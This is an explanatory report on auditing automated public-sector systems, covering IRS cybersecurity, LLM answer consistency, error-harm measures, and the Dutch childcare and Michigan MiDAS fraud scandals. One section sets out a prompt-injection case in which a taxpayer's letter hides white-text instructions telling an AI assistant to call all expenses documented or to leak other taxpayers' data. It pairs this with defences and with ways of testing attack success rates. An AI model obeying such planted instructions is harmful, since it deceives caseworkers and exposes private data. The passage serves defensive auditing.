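TIGTA also rates the IRS's whole information security program each year. Bracken (2026), in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*, reports TIGTA's September 2026 rating. The program did well enough at governance, incident response and recovery, but fell short at identifying risks, protecting systems and detecting intrusions. Six of the seven sampled systems had critical flaws that the IRS had not fixed within the required 30 days. The IRS also did not share an inventory of its critical software, which an auditor needs to tell whether the list of flaws is complete.

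The IRS disputed TIGTA's rating of its monitoring. The sample of seven systems is also small, and the finding concerns IRS systems in general, so it doesn't prove that any particular scoring model was exposed. But the weakness has lasted, since TIGTA had reached the same overall verdict a year earlier in *The IRS’s Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

Keeping up with repairs has become much harder. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a count of 97,664 newly published software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of them to people searching code with AI. Part of the increase arises because more organizations may now register flaws, according to the statistics website Zero Day Clock.

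VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of these flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar figure for flaws found by AI. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the number of published flaws rose by 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 percent.

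Even if attackers use only a small share of flaws, an agency with many unfixed ones can face a serious risk. Suppose a system has 50 unfixed flaws, each with an independent 1.4 percent chance of being one that attackers use. The probability that attackers use at least one is then 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51 percent. They may use it against a different organization, but the critical flaws in TIGTA's sample are probably more attractive to attackers than the average flaw.

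The 30-day limit is also slow compared with the attackers, as the title of Pogorelec (2026) shows: *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. An agency that fixed every flaw on day 30 would meet the rule, but most exploitation would already have started. It therefore makes sense to first repair the flaws that attackers already use, ahead of others with the same severity rating.

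Official lists of exploited flaws may be too slow to guide patching. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks that exploited flaws in a medical-records program running on decoy servers. The attacks began within 24 hours of the flaws' official registration in November 2026, and almost four weeks later the US government's list of exploited flaws included none of them. An auditor should ask how many days the agency took to fix each flaw that attackers were using, and what protected the system in the meantime.

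### Instructions hidden in documents

An ordinary scoring model receives numbers in fixed columns, so an entry in the rent column cannot make the software skip the income check. A language model is more exposed because it receives the agency's instructions and the taxpayer's document as one text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate the sentences it should follow from those it should only read. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material the model will process.

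Suppose the tax office asks the caterer about her van, and an AI assistant summarizes her reply for an employee, much as the IRS's pilot casework agent is meant to do. She adds an instruction at the foot of her letter, in white type on a white page, to describe every expense as fully documented. If the assistant follows it, the employee sees a reassuring summary and closes the case. An assistant that can also search other files and send messages might follow an instruction to disclose another taxpayer's data, so the possible harm depends heavily on what the agency allows the assistant to do.

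Agencies can tell the model to treat documents only as information, mark where each document begins and ends, and have a second program look for suspicious sentences. These defenses can stop many attacks, but they rely on software recognizing an instruction, and an attacker can keep rewording it. Instructions hidden in white text are easier to catch because the agency can compare the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page and investigate any difference.

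Restricting what the assistant can do is more dependable. If it can only fill in the date, seller and price of the van, a hidden instruction may still cause it to enter a wrong price but can't make it recommend closing the case. If it can open only the caterer's file, it can't reveal anyone else's data. An employee who must check the invoice before closing the case may also notice that it is missing.

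The auditor measures the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which a hidden instruction has its intended effect. In a hypothetical test, the auditor puts each of 20 instructions into 50 letters, and 12 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 1.2 percent. If that rate held for every letter, a fraud ring that sent 100 letters would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.988^100).

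One instruction can be much more dangerous than the average suggests. If 9 of the 12 successes came from the same instruction, it worked on 9 of 50 letters, or 18 percent, and an attacker who found it would use nothing else. The auditor should retest it on fresh letters, because the best of 20 instructions may have succeeded partly by luck. The test should also include instructions written by someone who knows the defenses, because a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks may only mean that the supplier has seen the list.

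### The IRS's chatbot records

IRS chatbots and voice bots handled 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, according to The Washington Times (2026). TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reviewed part of this service, the chatbot and live chats of the unit that handles unpaid taxes and missing returns. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and doesn't use a language model, so prompt injection is not a concern. The main problem was that the IRS had no reliable data on how well the service worked.

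The reports for 2023 and 2024 showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed three. IRS technicians thought employees might have left finished chats open, which would inflate the recorded time per chat. This can hardly explain the 603 figure, because the system closes chats automatically after four hours. If the software divides total chat time by the length of the reporting period, a one-hour report would need 603 hours of chat time to produce that figure, so the employee would have needed at least 151 chats in that hour. In December 2025 the IRS and its supplier were still looking for the cause.

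The reports also listed 635,684 codes for how chats ended, but only 613,056 chats. Employees had entered several codes for some chats and none for others. Because the missing codes partly offset the extra ones, the difference of 22,628 understates the number of wrong entries.

The resolution rate would be hard to interpret even if the records were perfect. TIGTA's rate of 46 percent includes people who gave up before reaching an employee. The IRS excludes them, which would raise the rate to about 58 percent. A chat counts as resolved in both figures even if the employee only referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS, and neither figure measures whether the answers were right.

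Taxpayers' opinions could have helped, but officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed responses to the chatbot's own survey. MeriTalk reports that 80 percent of taxpayers in IRS surveys found the agency's chatbots unhelpful, but that figure presumably comes from other surveys.

TIGTA tested the chatbot by typing in 53 keywords. For 44 of them, the chatbot either didn't recognize the term or gave an insufficient answer. Some entries brought up programming code. Of 206 menu paths, 29 had problems such as broken links. The IRS accepted all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had corrected the links and the answers. The IRS had already made the live chat service permanent in June 2025, without assessing whether the service was effective.

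### Why one correct answer is weak evidence

A preprogrammed chatbot normally gives the same answer to the same keyword, so testing each keyword once is usually enough. A language model's output is generally partly random, so it may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Slightly rewording the question can also change the answer.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this inconsistency in 18 models. Their 544 questions form 136 sets of four closely related versions, which differ, for example, in names or the order of clauses. The tasks are simple for people, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a plain formatting rule. Each model answered every version six times.

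The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. The researchers calculated that the same models would be right on all 16 tries, four at each of the four versions, only 86 percent of the time on average.

If a model gets c of n tries right, the chance that k tries drawn at random from them are all correct is

C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct tries out of six, the chance for four tries is 5/15, or one third. Suppose a model answers three versions of a question correctly every time and the fourth version five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96 percent, but its consistency score for that family is 1 × 1 × 1 × ⅓ = 33 percent.

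If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97^16). The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from versions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from versions it got wrong only sometimes. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any error had errors in just one of the four versions. A tester who tried only one version of such a family would usually have missed the errors.

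These percentages don't apply directly to tax questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development, so the set is harder for AI than its simplicity suggests. The models also worked without search tools or an agency's guidance. People make mistakes too, and a single person answered about 91 percent of the original versions correctly. The method does carry over to a tax assistant, as does the warning that a model can score high on a single try and still give unreliable answers.

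Kelly and colleagues also found that models were less reliable with images than with text. The nine best models scored 83 to 97 percent for consistency on text questions but 64 to 89 percent on questions with images. A higher reasoning setting raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks. An agency whose assistant reads photographed receipts therefore needs a separate test for images, and perhaps a simple program that checks whether the amounts add up.

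### Testing with repeated runs and reworded questions

The same approach works for a language model that answers taxpayers' questions. Tax experts write 150 common questions and agree on the answers. They then word each question four ways, for example as a worried caller or someone who misspells the name of a form might ask it. The auditor runs each wording four times, using the model version and settings that the public will use, and collects 2,400 answers.

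Suppose 2,328 answers are correct, or 97 percent. The 72 errors fall on 27 of the questions, so the assistant has answered 123 of the 150, or 82 percent, correctly all 16 times. If the agency's acceptance criterion is that 95 percent of questions must be answered correctly every time, the assistant fails. The 27 questions need different repairs. For nine of them, the assistant got one version wrong in all four runs, which may point to missing or outdated guidance. It got the other 18 wrong only occasionally, and the agency might give those a fixed answer approved by experts.

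Some versions of a test question should change a fact that changes the answer. In 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues classified, the model had solved the familiar form of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the altered detail. A tax assistant might make the same mistake with the US child tax credit, which a parent can claim only for a child under 17 at the end of the year. The auditor can ask about a child who turns 17 on December 31, and then about one who turns 17 a day later, on January 1. The age limit rules out that year's credit for the first child but not the second, so an assistant that gives the same answer to both has failed.

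Sixteen runs can still miss a rare error. If the assistant answers a question wrongly 5 percent of the time, it has a 44 percent chance of getting all 16 right (0.95^16). To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error with frequency p at least once, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − p)

runs, which is 59 for p = 0.05. Questions on which a wrong answer could cost someone a benefit or a filing deadline justify that many. The hidden-instruction tests need repetition as well, since an instruction that fails once may succeed on the next try.

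Running thousands of questions costs little, but grading the answers takes time. Kelly and colleagues used another language model as the grader. When they checked the answers it had marked wrong, only about 3 percent were possibly correct. That check can't reveal wrong answers that the grader marked right, which would worry a tax office more. A tax expert should therefore regrade a random sample of both the answers marked right and those marked wrong.

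The auditor should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a taxpayer who gets no answer can still call the IRS, while one who gets a wrong answer may act on it. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6 percent of runs in *Humanity's First Exam*, which lowered its consistency score from 67 to 63 percent. When a supplier replaces the model, the agency has to run all the questions again, because a newer model can fail a question that the old one always got right.

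## Measuring the harm that errors do

The damage a system causes depends on how many people it scores, what happens to those it scores wrongly, and how long it takes to correct a mistake, so an error rate alone does not measure that damage.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10 million people file tax returns and 1 percent of the returns are fraudulent. A model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent returns and 5 percent of the honest ones.

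| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Honest | 495,000 | 9,405,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Total | 585,000 | 9,415,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90,000 of the 585,000 flags, about 15 percent, are right. Honest filers are so numerous that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all the fraudsters. In general,

share of flags that are right = bt/(bt + (1 − b)f),

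where b is the *base rate* (the share of all returns that are fraudulent), t is the share of fraudulent returns that the model flags, and f is the share of honest returns that it flags.

If f rises by one percentage point, the model flags another 99,000 honest people and the share of correct flags falls to 13 percent. Raising t helps much less than lowering f. Even if the model caught every fraud, only 17 percent of its flags would be correct if it still flagged 5 percent of honest returns. For half of its flags to be correct at the original catch rate, it could flag no more than 0.9 percent of honest returns.

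A supplier can make the same model look far better by testing it on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest returns. Out of 100 of each, it flags 90 fraudulent returns and 5 honest ones, so 95 percent of its flags are right. An auditor should therefore recalculate that percentage using the agency's actual rate of fraud. Random examinations give the best estimate of that rate.

### Expected harm and what it hides

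The usual way to compare two kinds of error is to multiply the frequency of each by its cost and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ nᵢcᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of errors of type i in a year and cᵢ is the average cost of one. Suppose a false flag costs an honest filer $300 in delay and paperwork, and a missed fraud costs the Treasury $5,000. The expected harm is 495,000 × $300 + 10,000 × $5,000 = $198.5 million a year.

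With a higher cut-off, the model might flag only 2 percent of honest returns but catch 80 percent of the fraud. The expected harm would fall to 198,000 × $300 + 20,000 × $5,000 = $159.4 million. The higher cut-off is better only if a false flag costs more than about $168, so the auditor should ask how the agency arrived at its figure of $300. Agencies seldom record what a false flag costs other people, though they know fairly well what fraud costs them.

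A total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The false flags in the first calculation cost $148.5 million at $300 each, and the total would be the same if 4,950 people each lost $30,000. Most households can absorb a $300 loss, but a family that loses $30,000 can lose its home. The auditor should report the largest losses separately, for example as the number of people who lost more than a month's income.

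Software also repeats its errors. If every honest filer had an independent 5 percent chance of being flagged each year, only about 630 of the 9.9 million would be flagged five or more times in ten years. But a model reacts to circumstances that often stay the same from year to year, such as seasonal work or a disabled child's unusual expenses. In the worst case, the same 495,000 people would be flagged every year. The annual error rate is identical in both cases, so the auditor needs to follow individuals over several years to tell them apart.

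Some harm is irreversible. An agency can repay money with interest, but it cannot undo an eviction or give a child back the years spent in foster care. If an audit puts a price on these harms, a large enough saving can outweigh them. A separate acceptance criterion is safer, such as a rule that nothing is deducted from anyone's income until an official has confirmed the debt and the person has had a chance to object.

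### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes how the office stopped their payments and demanded back all the benefit they had ever received, sometimes over very small mistakes.

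In an invented case, a mother has childcare costs of €12,000. She receives €10,000 in benefit and has to pay the other €2,000 herself, but she can prove only €1,800 of that payment. A proportionate rule would reclaim the benefit on the unproven €200 of costs, or about €167. An all-or-nothing rule would reclaim the full €10,000, 60 times as much.

The tax office began using the software in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that looked for applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate claims. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. The tax office investigated the parents it selected and suspended their benefits.

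The model influenced whom officials investigated, while the rules determined how much those parents lost. Had officials picked the same number of parents at random, other families would have faced the same demands. The scandal also began nine years before the model. In its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the Ministerie van Financiën, the Dutch finance ministry, lists five signs that officials treated a parent with bias:

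- they stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- they demanded too many documents
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation
- they did not ask for information they knew was missing
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of these required a risk score. Officials also had a financial reason to be strict. As Amnesty International explains, the tax office had to justify its fraud detection by seizing enough money to cover the costs.

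This does not clear the model, because its use of second nationality could direct the harshest rules toward particular groups. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) called it "illegal, discriminatory and unfair", and in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of personal data. An audit of the model alone could have found the discrimination but would have missed the all-or-nothing demands.

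More than 1,600 children of affected parents went into care, according to Dutch News, but that figure doesn't separate out those who would have gone into care anyway. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognized 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim is due at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The government had also paid 115,368 children up to €10,000 each.

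The standard awards come to about €1.8 billion, but the total budget was €11.3 billion. The rest includes debts, further damage claims, payments to relatives, help from local councils, and a compensation office with almost 1,900 full-time posts. The government had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of official answers to the lower house of parliament. Counting only the money wrongly reclaimed would have greatly underestimated the harm.

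The number of victims is disputed. NL Times (2026) reported a claim that the government had wrongly compensated 20,000 parents. Officials had believed parents who said they never received a letter from the tax office, because they assumed the office's records of its letters were incomplete. The ministry has since concluded that the records are reliable, but it still rejects the claim because the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how a parent replied. It refuses to reassess everyone, which would be slow and distress the parents. An agency that keeps both its letters and the replies can avoid much of this uncertainty.

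Courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to one mother's children as well as to the mother. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the tax office had reclaimed large sums from her over eight years and deducted some of them from her other benefits, so her debts kept mounting. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that its ruling did not make the state liable to every victim's children.

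### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In the Netherlands, officials handled cases after the system scored them and before anyone was asked for money, but Michigan removed officials from this role in many cases. Its unemployment agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, Government Technology reports. The system decided cases dating back to 2007, some of them using data converted from older software, which caused further problems.

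Many accusations came from averaging wages. Employers report wages by the quarter, but unemployment benefit depends on earnings in each week. Suppose a cook earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Dividing her $6,000 by 13 weeks gives $462 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual incomes.

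Claimants who sued over MiDAS alleged that when it detected a discrepancy, it sent the person an online questionnaire and automatically found them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days, as a federal appeals court recounts in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment. If the cook had received $300 a week, she would have to repay $2,100 in benefits and pay $8,400 in penalties. She might not have known about the questionnaire, since someone who has found a new job has little reason to check an old benefits account.

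*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of the state's later review of the cases of people who had not appealed.

| Original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, 70 percent of the total. An earlier review of some of the cases found an error rate of 93 percent, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

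The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An auditor therefore needs two error rates, one for findings of overpayment and one for findings of intent. MiDAS may have correctly identified an overpayment, but records of wages and payments contain little evidence of what a claimant intended.

The software was only part of the cause, because averaging wages was agency practice. Averaged wages led to 72 percent of the reversals in a partial review of the cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency made some of the reversals for lack of proof, because it dropped cases based on averaged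 wages unless the employer supplied wages for each week, and employers often did not.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Bridge Michigan reports a $78 million contract to replace the system.

Refunds are a poor measure of the harm. In the partial review, the agency owed a refund in only 13 percent of the reversed cases, and the average refund was about $800. In many of the other reversed cases, it had never collected the penalty. An audit that counted only refunds would have recorded no loss for those people, although they had lived for years with an accusation and a large debt. Some of the falsely accused had also faced criminal charges.

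### The cost of missed fraud

An agency cannot avoid harm simply by flagging fewer people, because fraud also does damage. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the US government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, roughly 2 to 6 percent of the tax it is owed. The IRS told GAO that its screening of individual returns stopped $88 billion in invalid and potentially fraudulent refunds from 2018 through 2024, or about $12.6 billion a year.

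The same agency can err in both directions. A few years after wrongly accusing thousands of people through MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment agency paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. Almost all of it was federal money.

GAO's range describes the scale of the problem but cannot justify a particular cut-off. It includes tax evasion in the shadow economy, where people deliberately hide their business from the government. A model that scores tax returns has little chance of finding income that appears on no return. Choosing a cut-off requires an estimate of how much more fraud a lower one would catch. In the example at the start of this section, flagging one more percent of honest filers costs them 99,000 × $300 = $29.7 million. To offset this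 at $5,000 per fraud, the model would have to catch another 5,940 fraudulent returns, more than half of the 10,000 it misses.

The two kinds of harm also fall on different people. Fraud costs all taxpayers a little, while a false accusation may do great harm to one family. That is a reason to report the harms separately as well as in total.

### Power cuts and traffic delays

For electricity, the usual measure of harm is the *value of lost load* (VoLL), an estimate of how much customers value avoiding the loss of one megawatt-hour of supply. Economists derive it from surveys or from businesses' lost output. In 2024, the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a value of $35,000 per megawatt-hour for reliability planning. At that value, if a bad forecast forces an operator to cut off 500 MW for two hours, customers lose 1,000 megawatt-hours, worth $35 million.

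The value of lost load (VoLL) is an average over very different customers. The same power cut may interrupt one household's television and kill a neighbor who depends on a ventilator. The value also varies with the time of day, the weather, the length of the cut and how much warning customers get. An auditor should use VoLL to compare designs and list hospitals, water pumps and similar users separately.

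A single failure on a power grid can spread, as it did in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, so the average harm per error may depend mostly on rare events. Suppose 99 of 100 bad switching actions each cut off 50 megawatt-hours, and the other starts a cascade that cuts off 20,000. The average loss is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 20,000 ≈ 250 megawatt-hours, and the cascade accounts for 80 percent of it. If an auditor simulates 100 bad actions chosen at random, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that none of them causes a cascade. The measured average would then be 50 megawatt-hours, a fifth of the true figure. The auditor should therefore deliberately simulate the conditions in which cascades are likely, then weight the results by how often those conditions occur.

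The cost of a traffic delay is

vehicle-hours × people per vehicle × value of an hour.

The US Department of Transportation's guidance values an hour of local personal travel at half the hourly median household income. With the 2024 median of about $84,000 and 2,080 working hours a year, an hour is worth roughly $20. In the earlier junction example, five false vehicles caused five vehicle-hours of delay every hour, which costs about $150 an hour with 1.5 people per vehicle.

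By the same formula, delaying an ambulance with a crew of two for six minutes costs $4. The formula counts the crew's time but not the harm to the patient, so the auditor needs a separate limit on delays to emergency vehicles. Delays also spread when a queue reaches the junction behind it. If each waiting car takes up 7 meters, a 200-meter block holds 28 cars per lane. The 29th can block drivers going another way, and a simulation of one junction would leave out their delay.

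### Whether reviewers correct the score

Having officials check flags may not keep false ones from doing much harm, although agencies often argue that it does. For this to work in the tax example, officials would have to reject about 85 percent of the flags. They may learn to dismiss flags too quickly if they see that most are wrong, or trust the score if they never find out which ones were wrong.

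*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people defer to software, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, regardless of its source, but the civil servants in the third did not. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

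Reviewers can also catch a faulty score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. They had information from the caller and case records, so they did not have to rely on the score.

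Michigan's results are less encouraging. Reviews reversed 44 percent of the findings in cases that an investigator had seen, compared with 85 percent in the other cases. This difference does not prove that investigators prevented errors, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and may have referred those with stronger evidence. When a finding was reversed despite an investigator's involvement, the reason was often that it relied on averaged wages. The agency's own rules treated those averages as evidence, so investigators could not correct the mistake.

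The research therefore doesn't support assuming that officials generally follow scores blindly or that they generally correct them, so the auditor has to measure what happens at the agency being audited. A good place to start is the *override rate*, the share of flags that officials reject. If about 85 percent of flags are wrong and officials reject only 10 percent of all flags, they must be accepting most of the false ones. But an override rate of 85 percent wouldn't prove that the reviews work, because officials could also reach it by rejecting flags at random.

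A controlled test shows more clearly how much harm false scores do. The auditor takes 200 closed cases whose facts careful investigation has established, 100 honest and 100 fraudulent, and gives them all a high fraud score. Half of the officials see the scores and half do not. Suppose officials without the scores clear 80 of the honest cases and those with the scores clear 55. The false scores have then caused 25 more errors per 100 honest cases. The auditor should also check how many fraudulent cases each group clears, because a group that clears everyone would make no errors on the honest cases.

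Time per case shows whether officials can review each case properly. With 100 officials who each work 1,700 hours a year, the tax office has about 17 minutes for each of the 585,000 flags. If checking the documents takes an hour, the office has to hire more staff, flag fewer returns or accept superficial reviews. The auditor can compare this estimate with the times in the case-management system and look closely at officials who decide within seconds.

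### Appeals and the time to repayment

An appeal is the last chance to correct an error before the harm becomes permanent. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the Michigan agency's decisions that reached them. The state auditor found that only 8 percent of MiDAS fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so neither figure is an error rate for all decisions.

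Errors can be common even when appeals are rare. In Michigan, people settled 4,955 fraud cases through appeals and did not appeal another 62,784. When the state eventually reviewed the second group, it reversed about 70 percent. Many people had missed the deadline to appeal because the state unemployment agency failed to notify them properly. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the auditor told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people. An audit should therefore include a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, and check how many of the people affected received and opened the letter notifying them.

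In the Dutch compensation scheme, a second review changed the outcome for many parents. About 14,740 parents, a third of all recognized victims, failed a quick first check and were recognized only after a full assessment. Applicants won at least partly in 37 percent of the formal decisions on objections. That figure excludes nearly half of the closed objections, which ended in a settlement or a withdrawal, so it may understate how often an objection helped.

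The final measure is the time to repayment, which should run from the day the agency first withheld or took money until the person has all of it back. Counting from the appeal would leave out the months or years before the person knew they could appeal. The auditor should report the slowest tenth of cases along with the median, since long delays do the most damage.

Before an agency starts using a model, it should also estimate how quickly it could repay people if the model turned out to be wrong. The Dutch government lacked the capacity to repay people quickly. In September 2026, a foundation that handles claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The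 foundation had about 7,250 requests in July, and those alone would take two years at 300 a month. For some of the parents, the troubles began almost two decades ago.

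## From test results to an audit opinion

The tests in the earlier sections produce numbers, such as an escape rate or a share of wrong flags. An audit opinion is a judgement about whether those numbers support the operator's claim. It depends on how many cases the auditor tested, how the auditor chose them, and what the auditor could see.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all cases. If an auditor picks n cases at random and independently, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a medical paper on trials with few patients, sets this chance equal to a small value such as 5 percent and solves for p:

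(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

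Three hundred clean tests therefore support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100. A claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean tests, which is seven and a half years of renewals for the benefits agency that handles 40,000 a year. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor needs roughly 474,000 tests to support the same claim.

The rule counts only failures that the tester notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers that observing no harm does not prove a treatment harmless, and advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If an auditor's check detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 3,000 tests with no observed failures include 60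 claims from students, the limit is 0.1 percent for all claimants but 5 percent for students.

Running many tests is easier than making them independent. The grid forecast in the earlier example went through 28,800 runs, but these covered only 360 winter evenings. If no run had failed, the auditor could have estimated a failure rate below about 0.01 percent (3/28,800). But the 80 runs for each evening share the same weather. If they tend to fail together, the auditor effectively has 360 tests, and the limit rises to about 0.8 percent (3/360).

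A narrow pass may not be enough either. The benefit-fraud model flagged 190 of 5,000 honest claims, or 3.8 percent, against a limit of 4 percent. The auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 4.2 percent. If the measured rate stayed at 3.8 percent, the auditor would need roughly 25,000 honest claims to rule out a true rate above 4 percent with the same confidence.

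### Why an attacker breaks the rule of three

The rule of three applies to cases that arise by chance, not to cases an attacker chooses. Suppose one claim in a million contains a combination of answers that always gets past the fraud model. An auditor who tests 300,000 random claims has a 74 percent chance of never seeing it. A fraud ring that discovers the combination will use it on every claim and succeed every time.

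The auditor therefore has to search for weak spots, but testing mostly hard cases makes it impossible to estimate the average failure rate from them. An auditor who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look bad will also sometimes reject a good system because of a run of bad luck.

### Searching for hard cases and stopping at any time

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this problem. The auditor chooses each case based on earlier results and may stop at any time, yet the risk of a false alarm stays below a level fixed in advance.

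They define a *failure mode* as a group that makes up at least a share ε of all cases and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. The auditor tests two opposed hypotheses:

- The *model's hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists. Strong evidence against it means that the system is not robust.
- The *auditor's hypothesis* is that the auditor's search will have settled on a failure mode by the time it has used a budget of m cases. Strong evidence against it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

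The auditor tests the model's hypothesis by placing imaginary bets against the system. Suppose q is 90 percent correct answers, and the auditor suspects that the system gets only 70 percent right for seasonal workers. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and draws a seasonal worker's case at random. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the system really gets 90 percent right, the average multiplier is

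0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1,

so the bet gains nothing on average. The probability that such a stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the auditor continues. The auditor can therefore report a failure mode as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Four errors in nine cases are enough, since 3⁴ × 0.78⁵ ≈ 23.

The auditor may switch to a different group after any case but must draw cases at random within the chosen group. Deliberately picking a claim that is known to fail would invalidate the guarantee. An ordinary significance test does not allow the auditor to recalculate the p-value after every case and stop once it is low enough, because anyone who keeps doing this will eventually reject even a true hypothesis.

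Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before case m, no valid test of this kind can detect a pass more often than it would raise a false alarm. From case m onward, the auditor bets that the system is right. With a bet on 97 percent against the threshold of 90 percent, each right answer multiplies the stake by about 1.078, so the stake reaches 20 after 40 right answers in a row. One wrong answer cuts the stake to 30 percent.

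How much a pass shows depends on the auditor's skill. If the auditor's search is certain to find any existing failure mode eventually, a pass with a large enough search budget shows that the whole system is robust. A pass from a weak auditor shows only that this auditor found no failure mode.

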